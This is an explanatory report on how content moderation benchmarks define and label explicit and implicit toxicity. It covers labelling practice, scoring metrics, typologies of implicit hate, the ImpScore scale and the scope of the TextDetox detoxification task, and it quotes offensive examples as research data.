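# Explicit and implicit toxicity as the scope of content moderation benchmarks

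## How moderation systems and their benchmarks work

Content moderation means setting and enforcing rules for what people may post on an online service. On large platforms, software does most of the first sorting, because people post far more than human reviewers could read. Researchers and companies test this software with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of texts that people have labelled in advance. The more closely a system reproduces those labels, the better it scores.

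Much of this work concerns toxicity, meaning hostile, demeaning or offensive content that a moderation system should find. Toxicity is explicit when it is in the wording, as with a slur or an open threat, and implicit when a reader has to infer it. Many benchmarks cover only explicit toxicity. Judging what they leave out requires knowing how a moderation system reaches a decision and where the labels come from.

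### From a post to a decision

Suppose someone writes "Nobody asked you, idiot" under a news video, on a platform whose policy forbids insults aimed at other users. The comment first reaches a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories using patterns learned from labelled examples. The classifier returns a score, usually between 0 and 1. A high score means the comment resembles texts that people labelled as insults.

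Meta (2022) says that in its own pipeline, one model predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech. Based on that prediction, separate enforcement software determines whether to delete the post, demote it so that fewer people see it, or send it to human reviewers. The reviewers' decisions later serve as new training examples.

Thresholds determine what happens to a post at a given score. According to Kayyali (2025), in *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*, platforms have used hate speech classifiers that send a post to a reviewer at lower confidence and remove it automatically only at very high confidence. If the platform in the example reviews posts above 0.7 and removes them above 0.95, a comment that scores 0.82 goes to a person. Setting these thresholds is a policy choice. In January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would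 require much higher confidence before taking content down. Raising a removal threshold leaves more posts up even if the classifier doesn't change.

Perspective, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw has run since 2017, is the best-known source of toxicity scores. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that Jigsaw normalised the scores against a dataset that was half toxic and half harmless, a mix that no real comment section resembles. A score of 0.82 does not mean that 82 per cent of readers would find the comment toxic, nor does it measure severity. The service also processes only the first 501 characters of a text and takes no account of who is addressing whom, so "Nobody asked you, idiot" gets the same score between old friends as between strangers.

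### How people build a labelled dataset

The first step is to collect texts. Toxic posts make up a small share of most online conversation, so a random sample would contain few of them. Dataset builders therefore usually look where they expect to find more. *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues, 2025) merged ten existing datasets, whose builders searched in various ways. One group used a lexicon (a list of offensive words) to find tweets. Others started from tweets containing the phrase "call me sexist", Reddit comments with particular slurs, or sentences on Stormfront, a white supremacist forum.

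The way a dataset is collected affects how much of it is labelled unsafe. In the merged data, 98 per cent of the slur comments carry the label "unsafe", against 11 per cent of the Stormfront sentences. The slur dataset consists almost entirely of comments that its builders selected for their offensive words, while the forum dataset includes whatever members wrote, most of which the annotators did not class as hate. The difference therefore does not show that Stormfront is milder than Reddit. Machlovi and colleagues also point out that a collection built around explicit terms may miss implicit hate speech.

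Next, the builders write guidelines for the annotators, the people who assign the labels. Small differences in wording can change which comments are labeled toxic. Jigsaw's public definition says a toxic comment is both rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. Hartmann and colleagues found that the instructions to annotators joined these two conditions with "or", so a comment could be labeled toxic for rudeness alone. Perspective's training data therefore followed a broader definition than the one its users read.

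Several annotators usually label each text, and dataset builders combine their answers by majority vote or with a statistical model. For Measuring Hate Speech, one of the ten datasets, 7,912 annotators produced 135,556 sets of answers on 39,565 comments, or about 3.4 per comment. They answered ten questions about each comment, on matters such as disrespect and dehumanisation, and the builders turned the answers into a continuous score. Machlovi and colleagues fitted this dataset into their own two categories by counting every comment that scored above 0.5 as unsafe.

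Builders then report how often the annotators agreed. A raw percentage would flatter them, because people who mostly answer "not toxic" will agree often by luck. Two annotators who each call 10 per cent of texts toxic would agree on 82 per cent of the texts even if they labelled at random. Measures such as Cohen's kappa correct for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

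If the two annotators agree on 91 per cent of the texts, kappa is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Krippendorff's alpha, another common measure, is based on the same idea and also works with many annotators who each label only some of the texts. A low value can result from careless work or vague guidelines, but it can also result from texts that people simply read in different ways.

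Some labels that survive this process are still wrong. The merged dataset, for example, includes a tweet labelled "unsafe" in which the author admits to having eaten yellow snow as a child. *Confronting Abusive Language Online*, a survey by Kiritchenko, Nejadgholi and Fraser (2020), reports that a 2018 re-examination of two widely used datasets questioned 10 to 15 per cent of the labels.

Finally, the builders divide the texts into a training set, from which a classifier learns, and a test set. Machlovi and colleagues used 90 per cent for training and 10 per cent for testing. The split prevents a system from scoring well by memorising answers. It does not protect against a flaw in the definition, because both sets come from the same sample and the same guidelines. A classifier that learns the flaw in training will score well for repeating it in the test.

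### Scoring a system

In a hypothetical test set of 1,000 posts, 100 are toxic. A system flags 80 posts, of which 60 are toxic and 20 are harmless.

- Precision is the share of flagged posts that are toxic: 60 / 80, or 75 per cent.
- Recall is the share of toxic posts that the system flags: 60 / 100, or 60 per cent.

False alarms lower a system's precision, and missed toxicity lowers its recall. Lowering the threshold normally raises recall but reduces precision. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which here is 0.67. It is closer to the lower of the two values, so a high F1 requires both high precision and high recall.

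Accuracy, the share of all posts that the system classifies correctly, is less useful for rare content. The system above reaches 94 per cent, but a system that flags nothing would still reach 90. Kayyali warns that a platform could mean any of these measures when it calls its classifier "99% accurate".

Research papers often report macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each category. On their merged dataset, Machlovi and colleagues measured a macro F1 of 0.77 for OpenAI's moderation tool, 0.74 for Llama Guard, an openly available moderation model, and 0.89 for their own model, SafePhi. The test used a tenth of the dataset and SafePhi had trained on the rest, so some of its lead may come from having learned how unsafe content is labelled in that dataset. The study's results on GPT-HateCheck, a set of machine-written test sentences, support this reading. The established tools averaged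 0.92 there, and SafePhi performed about as well once it had trained on a tenth of the set.

### Toxicity, abuse, hate speech and profanity

Four terms recur, and their meanings overlap. Profanity is swearing or obscene language, whether or not it has a target. "This fucking traffic" is profane but insults nobody. Kiritchenko and colleagues use "abusive language" broadly, for any language that could offend, demean or marginalise another person, from obscenities to threats. Hate speech attacks people for a protected characteristic such as race or religion. Jigsaw uses "toxicity" for rude or unreasonable language in general. "Nobody asked you, idiot" is toxic and abusive but isn't hate speech. A polite demand to bar one religion's followers from public office contains no profanity but would count as hate speech under many definitions.

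Datasets do not keep to these distinctions. Researchers have studied flaming, cyberbullying, harassment, microaggressions or stereotyping, each with a different focus. Definitions of a single term can also vary. Kiritchenko and colleagues note that some messages count as hate speech in one well-known dataset but would not meet the definition in two others. Practitioners' usage also varies. Iyer (2024), in *Examining the Use of the Words “Health” and “Toxicity” in Content Moderation*, summarises an interview study of volunteer moderators of Facebook groups, who applied "toxic" to an exchange, a person or a whole group. One moderator, from Mexico, associated the word with masculinity, and another knew it only from talk about romantic relationships.

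A merged dataset keeps these differences. One of the ten datasets that Machlovi and colleagues combined sorted tweets about political protest by whether they concerned force or peace. The merged version treats "force" as unsafe, so a tweet reporting that more tear gas had been fired at a protest in Hong Kong is in the same category as racial slurs.

### From word lists to language models

The simplest automatic filter compares each post with a list of forbidden words. It takes little computation and is predictable, but it misses misspelled words and flags innocent uses of listed ones. For images and video, platforms began early on to check uploads for copies of known material. YouTube announced its copyright-matching system, Content ID, in 2007, and Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed PhotoDNA in 2009 to detect known images of child sexual abuse. Because these systems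 only recognize known material, their approach doesn't help with newly written sentences.

Trained classifiers generalise from examples. Kayyali dates their rapid spread to June 2017, when Google scientists published a method that made machine learning systems easier to train. Perspective appeared in the same year. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, and the New York Times was among the publishers that used it.

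The newest systems use large language models (LLMs), programs trained on vast amounts of text to process and produce language. A developer can give the model the written policy and a post and ask whether the post breaks the policy. Machlovi and colleagues, for example, used a prompt that requires the model to answer "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, to name the categories that the text violates. With this approach, a developer can change the rules by editing the policy, whereas a conventional classifier would need new labels and new training. However, when the same researchers gave a model of this kind all their safety rules at once, its scores became much less informative, and they had to train it further on the combined rules.

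This change is well advanced by December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day, cites lower demand for a standalone tool, and offers no direct help with migration. On the support forum of the discussion software maker Discourse, site owners who asked for a replacement were referred to its general AI and automation features. Developers can also choose OpenAI's free moderation service, which has thirteen fixed categories, or models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma that accept a policy in the prompt. Hartmann and colleagues caution that with such models, the choice of definition shifts to whoever writes the prompt.

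Among the platforms, Meta has described its plans in the most detail. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would deploy more advanced AI for enforcement over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. The new tools run on LLMs, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that the tools had replaced half of all requests for human review by June and that Meta aimed to replace 90% for certain types of content by the end of the year.

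Sources disagree on how well these systems handle indirect language. Meta says that they can adapt to code words, slang and the meanings of emoji, but its example in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) is a fake sporting goods shop that the software recognised from its low prices and odd web address, rather than a coded insult. The company also reports that its systems make 13 per cent fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10 per cent more violations. These are averages, with no separate figure for veiled hostility. In *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026), employees describe systems that often miss nuance, particularly outside English, and remove posts that should stay. Meta rejects the claim that its moderation is dysfunctional. *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), published by the Oversight Board, which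 reviews Meta's moderation decisions, lists sarcasm, humour and coded language among the known difficulties of LLMs.

### The same systems under different definitions

A benchmark could help to settle such a dispute, provided that its labels cover the language in question. Return to the 1,000 posts, and suppose that 60 of the 100 toxic posts are explicit and 40 implicit. System A is the one described earlier, and the 60 toxic posts it flags are exactly the explicit ones. System B flags everything that A does, plus 30 of the implicit posts. The F1 values depend on what the benchmark's builders did with the 40 implicit posts:

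| Treatment of the 40 implicit posts | F1 of system A | F1 of system B |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled toxic | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Left out of the test set | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Labelled non-toxic | 0.86 | 0.71 |

If the benchmark's builders label the implicit posts toxic, B scores clearly higher than A. If they leave those posts out, the two systems tie. If they keep the posts but label them harmless, each one B flags counts as a false alarm, and A scores higher.

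These numbers are invented, but definitions have changed real results too. Hartmann and colleagues report that when researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used set of text prompts, with a later version of Perspective, the number of prompts rated toxic fell by 49 per cent. Of the 241 papers on Perspective that they collected, 29 used it to filter training text for language models and 61 used it to evaluate such models. When the same tool does both, the evaluation misses the filter's errors because it makes the same ones.

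A benchmark's definition of toxicity therefore determines which failures its users can see. If it counts only overt wording, it can miss failures to detect implicit toxicity. Whether a wider definition is worthwhile depends on how many failures the narrow one misses and on the drawbacks of widening it.

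## What separates explicit from implicit toxicity

Researchers agree that some toxic texts are openly hostile and others are not, but they define the boundary differently. The scope of an explicit-only benchmark therefore depends on the definition its builders used.

### A typology with four cells

By 2017, separate groups of researchers were working on cyberbullying, hate speech and offensive language. In *Understanding Abuse*, Waseem, Davidson and colleagues (2017) reduced the differences between these tasks to whether the abuse targets a specific person or organisation rather than a whole category of people, and whether it is explicit or implicit.

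| | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Directed at a person | "Nobody asked you, idiot" | "Hey Brendan, you look gorgeous today. What beauty salon did you visit?" |
| Aimed at a group | "Immigrants are scum" | "most of them come north and are good at just mowing lawns" |

The implicit examples are from the paper. The explicit examples are milder than the paper's, which are mostly slurs and threats. In another conversation, the remark to Brendan could be a compliment. The remark about lawns is about an ethnic group, but only the context shows who "them" refers to.

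Waseem and colleagues call abuse explicit when its potential to be abusive is unambiguous, for instance because it contains a slur. They call it implicit when the language does not immediately imply or denote abuse. They compare this to the distinction in linguistics between denotation, what a word literally means, and connotation, what people associate with it. They expected word lists to work fairly well for detecting explicit abuse, though not on their own.

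The target matters too, since annotators can more easily judge a remark when they can see its victim. A remark can also be openly hostile without naming its target. *ParsHate* (Bokaei, Magdy and Webber, 2026) labelled 10,000 Persian tweets, recording separately whether the hostility was implicit and whether the target was. Only 7 per cent of the hateful tweets expressed their hostility implicitly, but 35 per cent did not name the group they attacked. One tweet mourns Mahsa Amini, whose case became a focus of protest in Iran in 2022, and curses the "bastards" responsible without saying that it means the state. A model trained on the dataset recognised the hate but identified the target as women, apparently because the tweet mentions "this girl".

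### Three tests for the same line

Typical explicit abuse contains an offensive word, states its hostile claim outright and immediately strikes readers as hostile. When a text has only some of these features, whether it is labeled explicit or implicit depends on which feature the annotators look for. The literature contains a test for each feature, and papers often mix these tests.

Under the word test, a toxic text is explicit if it contains an offensive word and implicit if it does not. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Eder (2021), in *Implicitly Abusive Language*, define implicit abuse as abuse not conveyed by unambiguously abusive words, such as "dumbass" or "scum". They checked every abusive post in eight datasets against a lexicon to estimate how much implicit abuse the datasets contained. Yin and Zubiaga (2022), in *Hidden behind the obvious*, did much the same with a list of 1,532 slurs and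 298 swear words. They acknowledge that this definition differs from the linguistic and social meanings of "implicit".

Under the inference test, a text is implicit if readers have to work out the hostile claim from something else the writer said. *Latent Hatred* (ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues, 2021) defines implicit hate speech this way, as coded or indirect language that disparages a protected group or person. Its examples of indirectness are sarcasm, metaphor and circumlocution (talking around a subject).

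Under the recognition test, a text is explicit if most readers would recognize the hostility at once. Waseem and colleagues rely on this test when they write that the abusiveness of their explicit examples should be apparent to the reader. The result depends on who the readers are, because a reference that is obvious to members of a forum can be meaningless to everyone else.

Few definitions use only one test. *Towards a comprehensive taxonomy of online abusive language informed by machine leaning* (Hosseini Moghaddam, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) builds a classification from the labels of 18 datasets. It describes explicit abuse as direct, easy to recognise and often containing slurs, which covers all three tests. The guidelines of Bokaei and colleagues (September 2026) combine the word test with the inference test by defining implicit hate as hostility without direct slurs or overt statements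 of hatred.

ElSherief and colleagues define implicit hate as hate that the reader must infer, but they looked for it by filtering out words. Before annotation, they removed tweets that contained a term from either of two lists of slurs and swear words. Annotators still labelled 933 of the remaining tweets as explicit hate, so they evidently thought a tweet could be explicit without any of the listed words.

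### Where the tests disagree

Five short examples show how much the results can differ. The entries for the recognition test are estimates, because only a survey of readers could determine them.

| Text | Word test | Inference test | Recognition test |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Immigrants are rats" | Implicit | Debatable | Explicit |
| "That was fucking brilliant, mate" | Offensive word, no toxicity | No hostile claim | No hostility |
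| "He called me a [slur] on the bus" | Offensive word, no toxicity | No hostile claim by the writer | Hostility, but not the writer's |
| "Women make worse leaders than men" | Implicit | Explicit | Explicit to many readers |
| "Jews are good at making money" | Implicit | Implicit | Readers may disagree |

The comparison with rats contains no slur, but hardly anyone would miss its hostility. The inference test gives no clear answer, because the sentence is a metaphor, though one so familiar that readers barely need to interpret it. Datasets classify such comparisons differently. Wiegand and colleagues treat "dehumanization" as a subtype of implicit abuse, even when the writer directly equates a group with animals. Hosseini Moghaddam and colleagues report that CAD, a dataset of Reddit posts, counts it as explicit. In the Persian tweets, annotators labelled a reference to "beasts like Trump"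 implicit and a tweet calling celebrities "little lapdogs" explicit, although the second tweet also contains a vulgar verb, which may explain its label.

The distinction between explicit and implicit toxicity applies only to text already judged hostile. Friendly profanity and reported slurs fall outside it because neither is toxic, but a lexicon used on its own flags both because it only matches words. In one of the three Twitter datasets that Yin and Zubiaga examined, 96 per cent of the posts labelled neither hateful nor offensive contained a listed word. That figure is unusually high because the dataset's builders had searched for tweets with terms from a slur list that Yin and Zubiaga also used. In the other two datasets it was 6 and 8 per cent. Hosseini Moghaddam and colleagues put such uses in a separate class, "non-hateful slurs", which includes slurs that the targeted group has reclaimed.

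The sentence about women leaders shows most clearly how the word test and the inference test differ. It is politely worded, so a lexicon would not flag it, but it states its demeaning claim in full, so readers don't have to infer it. People may also disagree about whether such a sentence is toxic at all. *ToxiFrench* (Delaval, Yang et al., 2025), which labels French forum comments, defines content as toxic if it can cause distress or make people feel unwelcome or unsafe. Even with this broad definition, the annotators wondered whether a political view on immigration was toxic or merely one they rejected.

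The hostility in the "positive" stereotype comes from an old accusation of greed that the sentence does not mention. Wiegand and colleagues point out that a system that first filters for negative statements would miss many such remarks. They also note that the insult depends on the group. "Women are good at making money" has the same form but matches no common prejudice, so a reader has to know the stereotype to notice the hostility.

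These disagreements affect how messages are labelled. Ocampo, Sviridova and colleagues (2023), in *An In-depth Analysis of Implicit and Subtle Hate Speech Messages*, re-examined messages from seven hate speech datasets. They counted a message as explicit if the dictionary meaning of its words was hateful and as implicit if readers had to go beyond the literal meaning. They kept 617 messages from the corpus of ElSherief and colleagues, all originally labelled implicit, and relabelled 317 of them as explicit. ToxiGen is a machine-written dataset whose hateful texts are supposed to be implicit, but they classed 183 of these texts as explicit and 170 as implicit.

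Ocampo and colleagues also distinguished implicit messages from subtle ones, which are elusive or disguise their point through sentence structure. They call one message explicit but subtle because it hides a racial slur in a modest aside about the writer's poor knowledge of American law. Another message, "I'm either in North Florida or Nigeria sometimes i can't tell the difference", is implicit because no word in it is hateful, but they consider its meaning plain. Of their 11,247 hateful messages, 1,238 were implicit and only 260 were subtle, so at least 79 per cent of the implicit ones were not subtle. Implicit hostility is therefore often easy to recognise, at least for annotators trained in linguistics.

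A lexicon can only check for the words it lists, so its accuracy depends on the list. Wiegand and colleagues read 500 abusive texts without a listed word from each of five datasets and found that an average of 14.5 per cent contained an abusive word that the lexicon lacked. In one dataset the share was 34.4 per cent. Lexicons can also misclassify threats. Many would class "I will kill you" as implicit because it contains no slur or swear word, although understanding the threat requires no inference.

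The definition of "explicit" determines which texts a benchmark of explicit toxicity leaves out. If its builders keep only toxic texts that contain listed words, they lose open threats, animal comparisons and polite claims that a group is inferior, along with sarcasm and coded hate. If they keep every text that states hostility outright, they retain the threats and the polite claims. A reasonable compromise is to count a text as explicit if the toxicity is in the wording itself, so an open threat is explicit even if it contains no listed word. Polite generalisations fit this division least well. Wiegand and colleagues and ElSherief and colleagues both classify them as implicit.

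### Kinds of implicit toxicity

Wiegand and colleagues drew up their subtypes partly from earlier research and partly from reading the datasets. They distinguish the following kinds in text:

| Subtype | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotype | Makes an overgeneralised claim about a group | "Men should drive and women should cook" |
| Perpetrator | Presents a whole group as criminal or evil | A claim that a religion's followers rob the elderly |
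| Comparison | Likens a person to something unflattering | "You sing like a dying bird" |
| Dehumanisation | Describes people as animals, machines or diseases | A remark that members of a group "waddle" through the streets |
| Euphemistic construction | Puts hostility mildly, often through negation | "I'm not excited about your existence" |
| Call for action | Demands punishment or harm | "He should be given 5000 volts!" |
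| Joke | Demeans people through humour | A riddle whose answer belittles disabled athletes |
| Sarcasm | Expresses the opposite of what the writer means | "It's always fun watching sports with a woman in the room" |
| Rhetorical question | Makes a statement in the form of a question | "Did Stevie Wonder choose these 'models'?" |

Some entries on this list need little or no inference because the list is based on the word test. A writer who accuses a religious group of robbing the elderly states the accusation outright. Wiegand and colleagues count this as abuse because it is about a group, whereas saying that a neighbour beats his wife may simply be an accusation. They expected software to detect perpetrator claims fairly reliably, since these depend on a limited set of verbs such as "steal" or "murder". They thought jokes, sarcasm and rhetorical questions would be much harder because these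 require knowledge of the world. To understand the question about models, for example, a reader has to know that Stevie Wonder is blind.

The list is not complete. Wiegand and colleagues could not assign about a quarter of the texts they read to any subtype. Some were only a word or two, such as "Ouch!", and many made sense only with a link or image that the dataset did not include.

ElSherief and colleagues started from different material, the tweets of prominent American hate groups and replies on their timelines. Their six categories mostly describe what a message is meant to achieve:

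- White grievance presents the majority as the real victims of racism, as in "Black lives matter and white lives don't? Sounds racist."
- Incitement to violence includes displays of the group's unity and power, and praise for known hate groups and ideologies.
- Inferiority language implies that one group is worth less than another. "It's not a coincidence the best places to live are majority white" is an example, and comparisons with animals or disease also belong here.
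- Irony covers sarcasm, humour and satire that demean a protected group.
- Stereotypes and misinformation link a group with crime or terrorism, or spread falsehoods such as Holocaust denial.
- Threatening and intimidation includes demands to take away a group's rights or opportunities, for example "All immigration of non-whites should be ended."

The last example does not fit ElSherief and colleagues' definition of implicit hate as coded or indirect language, because it is a direct demand that merely lacks an offensive word. The categories can also overlap. For example, a sarcastic tweet about crime in a minority neighbourhood could go under irony or stereotypes. Crowd workers agreed on the category less than 30 per cent of the time, so ElSherief and colleagues trained three research assistants, who reached a kappa of 0.61 and later 0.55. The six categories covered 98.6 per cent of the implicit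 hate in their sample, far better coverage than Wiegand and colleagues achieved, but the sample came from organised hate groups in one country.

Neither list can replace the other, because one sorts mainly by linguistic form and the other mainly by message. A developer who sees the label "sarcasm" knows what a system has to decode, but not whether the hidden message is a jibe at a friend or a demand for segregation. Both lists also lack a separate category for soft hate, a reasonable-sounding argument that leads readers to a hostile conclusion without stating it.

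### Degrees of implicitness

Both lists assume that a text is either explicit or implicit, but annotators often find it hard to decide which. Agreement among the three annotators of the Persian tweets was 0.69 on whether a tweet was hateful but only 0.51 on whether the hate was implicit. Agreement was lowest, at 0.43, for references to culture or history, which the annotators did not all recognise.

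*ImpScore* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) replaces the two categories with a scale. It defines implicitness as the distance between what a sentence literally means and what the speaker intends by it. "I'm finding it a bit hard to concentrate" is more implicit than "You are talking too loudly" when both are meant as the same complaint, because its literal meaning is further from that complaint.

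To measure this distance, a language model first converts the sentence into a list of numbers. ImpScore derives two shorter lists from it, one for the literal meaning (s) and one for the intended meaning (p), and converts the second so that the two are comparable. The score is

implicitness = 1 − cos(s, p)

The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions, so the score runs from 0 for the most explicit sentences to 2 for the most implicit.

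Nobody can observe an intended meaning directly, so ImpScore learns from comparisons. Wang and colleagues assembled 56,290 pairs, each containing an implicit sentence and an explicit one with a similar meaning. They drew on 13 existing datasets, and GPT-3.5 wrote some of the explicit sentences. They also paired each implicit sentence with an unrelated explicit one. Training penalizes ImpScore unless it scores the implicit sentence at least 0.5 higher than the explicit one. For example, scores of 1.2 and 0.9 differ by 0.3, so the penalty is 0.2.

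On pairs not used in training, ImpScore gave the implicit sentence the higher score 95 per cent of the time. The implicit sentences averaged 1.30 and the explicit ones 0.51. Wang and colleagues also asked ten people to arrange sets of four sentences from most explicit to most implicit, and compared their answers with the intended order on a measure where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation. The participants' averages ranged from 0.53 to 1, and ImpScore reached 0.73 on one half of the topics and 0.80 on the other. This suggests that people can rank implicitness fairly consistently, although the sample was small and the sentences were written to differ in how implicit they were.

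The measure gave a very low average score to a hate speech dataset whose builders had searched for particular words, as the word test would predict. ToxiGen also scored low, which fits Ocampo and colleagues' finding that many of its texts are explicit. Wang and colleagues then sorted hateful texts from three datasets into eight bands by score and tested GPT-4-Turbo, a small Llama model and OpenAI's moderation tool. In two datasets, all three systems missed more hate as implicitness rose. In the third, GPT-4-Turbo and Llama improved again in the highest band, where the texts were very similar to one another. The systems date from 2024, so the results don't establish how well current ones perform, but they show that a single average can hide a steep decline in detection.

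A scale still depends on how implicitness is defined. ImpScore was trained on sentences that earlier researchers had labelled implicit using various tests, so its scores depend on their choices. Like Perspective's, its scores do not reflect who is addressing whom. It also measures indirectness in general, so a tactful hint to a roommate about the dishes can score as high as a veiled insult.

### Rude tone and intolerant content

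Another objection to a simple split is that "toxic" covers both how people speak and what they say. *Beyond Hate* (Herrmann, Eder and colleagues, 2026) takes this distinction from communication research. Incivility is a rude, disrespectful or dismissive tone. It includes profanity, derogatory attacks on people, and aspersions, which are attacks on the credibility of groups or institutions. Intolerance is content that threatens democracy and pluralism, such as racism, religious or political intolerance, prejudice against disabled people, denial of equal rights and support for violence. People who are rude may still be contributing to a political debate, whereas people who express intolerance are trying to exclude others from it.

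Herrmann and colleagues applied both labels to 2,030 memes from Hateful Memes, a widely used benchmark of images with text:

| | Tolerant | Intolerant |
|---|---|---|
| Civil | 50% | 6% |
| Uncivil | 13% | 31% |

Three in ten uncivil memes were not intolerant, and about one in six intolerant memes was civil. These shares apply to a deliberately constructed benchmark, not to memes in general. The two labels also partly overlap by definition, because derogatory language about a demographic group counts as an uncivil attack and is usually intolerant as well.

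Tone is separate from explicitness. A polite demand to bar one religion's followers from public office is civil in tone but openly intolerant. The question about Stevie Wonder is rude but implicit, and it attacks no one's rights or identity. A benchmark that looks for offensive wording tends to include rude disagreement and leave out civil intolerance, even when it is stated directly.

The original "hateful" label in Hateful Memes mostly reflects content, matching the intolerance label for 89 per cent of the memes and the incivility label for 80 per cent. When Herrmann and colleagues trained the image-and-text model Qwen2.5-VL on the hateful label, it missed 58 per cent of the hateful memes and wrongly flagged 4 per cent of the others. When they trained it on their own labels, it missed 36 per cent of the intolerant memes and wrongly flagged 9 per cent of the others. Because the two results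 concern different targets, they do not prove that a model trained on the new labels would catch more of the same memes. They do show that the choice of label affects the balance between missed toxicity and false alarms.

Political intolerance, such as calls to eliminate political opponents, was the main exception. Only 35 per cent of these memes were labelled hateful, compared with more than 90 per cent of the racist ones. The benchmark's definition of hate lists characteristics such as race, religion and disability but not political views, so the gap is unsurprising. A developer who sees only a model's score on the benchmark could not tell that the definition leaves out political views.

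## Why benchmark builders restrict toxicity to overt wording

Some benchmark builders deliberately exclude implicit toxicity and explain why, while others miss it because of how they search for texts. How the implicit cases were handled affects what a classifier learns from the data.

### Three ways to leave implicit toxicity out

A builder who wants only explicit toxicity can keep a sarcastic remark such as "It's always fun watching sports with a woman in the room" in the dataset and label it non-toxic, or remove it once an annotator or a program has recognised it as implicit. The remark may also never enter the dataset, because the builder searched for slurs and it contains none.

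A classifier learns to let such remarks through only if they are labeled "non-toxic". Training adjusts the classifier to reduce a penalty that depends on each text's label and the score the classifier gives the text, p. A common penalty is −ln(p) if the label is "toxic" and −ln(1 − p) if it is "non-toxic". If one such remark scores 0.8, the penalty is 0.22 with the label "toxic" and 1.61 with the label "non-toxic". The larger penalty pushes the score down, along with the scores of similar remarks. If the remark is missing from the data, nothing pushes its score in either direction.

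A classifier can still miss kinds of toxicity that were absent from its training data. If nearly every toxic example contains a swear word and hardly any harmless one does, the classifier can achieve a low training loss by detecting swear words alone. Adding labelled examples of sarcasm may fix this. If the data already contain mislabelled sarcasm, the builder first has to find and correct those labels.

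Wrong labels can be unintentional. Wiegand and colleagues suggest that annotators may notice explicit abuse more readily than implicit abuse, and they would then label the abuse they overlook as harmless. A narrow definition can have the same effect, as it did for most of the politically intolerant memes in Hateful Memes.

### A benchmark of what people can rewrite

The TextDetox organisers stated openly that they restricted toxicity to overt wording. TextDetox is a shared task, a competition in which research teams build systems for the same data and the organisers score the results. The systems detoxify text, which means they rewrite a toxic text in neutral words while keeping its content. For example, a system should turn "delete the page and sh*t up" into "delete the page". PAN, a series of shared tasks on text analysis, hosted the competition in nine languages in 2024 and fifteen in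 2025.

PAN's task web page, *Multilingual Text Detoxification (TextDetox) 2024* (2024), limits the task to explicit toxicity, which it describes as "obscene and rude lexicon where still there is meaningful neutral content present". It excludes implicit types such as sarcasm, passive aggression and "direct hate to some group where no neutral content can be found".

Direct hate such as "Immigrants are scum" is explicit under the word test, the inference test and the recognition test, because it contains an offensive word, states its claim outright and is obviously hostile. TextDetox still excludes it because nothing neutral remains once the hostility is removed. According to PAN, such texts are hard to rewrite so that the intent becomes non-toxic. The criterion is therefore whether someone can rewrite a text to be non-toxic, and "explicit" is only a rough name for it.

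Dementieva, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2024), in *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2024*, define the scope slightly differently. They include texts with vulgar or profane wording, whether the overall message is neutral or toxic, but exclude hateful messages that directly insult people or groups. The language teams applied this differently. For Hindi, the organisers took only the offensive and profane posts from a dataset that labels hate speech separately, and a researcher judged 1,007 of these 2,328 posts to be rewritable. Amharic annotators who could not rewrite a tweet had to choose a reason, and one option was that it was hate speech. The German data, by contrast, drew partly on comments that two experts had classed as hate speech.

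Dementieva, Babakov and Panchenko (2024), in *MultiParaDetox*, describe how they built the Russian, Ukrainian and Spanish data:

1. They took texts from existing toxicity or hate speech datasets, or searched for obscene words. Toxic keywords had to make up less than half of a sentence, so that some content would remain.
2. Crowd workers rewrote each text politely or marked it as impossible to rewrite. One of the reasons they could give was that removing the insults would change the content too much.
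3. Other workers checked whether the original and the new version meant the same.
4. A final check established whether the new version was still offensive.

The filter for texts that could not be rewritten removed 20 per cent of the Ukrainian texts, 54 per cent of the Spanish and 65 per cent of the Russian. The Ukrainian texts came from a search for obscene words, while many of the Spanish texts came from hate speech data. Dementieva and colleagues attribute the higher Spanish figure to that hate speech data. These shares do not measure how much implicit toxicity the filter removed, because workers also rejected meaningless texts and texts without insults.

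One of the Russian examples uses obscene words to tell someone not to care about something, then calls them a homophobic slur. The polite version is "You don't have to worry about that". The slur is a direct insult, but the text qualified because the rest of the sentence made sense without it.

### What changed in 2025

Two participating teams describe the scope of the 2025 edition in much the same terms. Farid, Ahmad and colleagues (2025), in *HF_Detox at TextDetox CLEF 2025*, write that the emphasis is on rudeness and swear words rather than subtler forms such as sarcasm. Dang and D'Elia (2025), in *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025*, repeat the requirement of neutral content, but they list coded hate speech as an excluded type, whereas the 2024 web page listed direct hate towards a group. Someone who read only their summary would expect open hate towards a group to be in scope.

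The way the organisers chose texts for the six new languages suggests otherwise. Dementieva, Protasov and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2025*, describe a different procedure for each language:

| Language | How the builders chose texts |
|---|---|
| French | A language model rejected comments that it judged impossible to rewrite |
| Japanese | An annotator dropped sentences that were toxic throughout or not toxic at all |
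| Hebrew | A language model sorted comments into explicitly offensive, implicitly offensive and harmless, and the builders kept only the explicit ones |
| Hinglish (mixed Hindi and English) | A researcher took openly and covertly aggressive posts, provided that they were rewritable |
| Italian | The builders excluded tweets that were not toxic enough or too severe |
| Tatar | The builders searched for toxic words and used a program that recognises anger |

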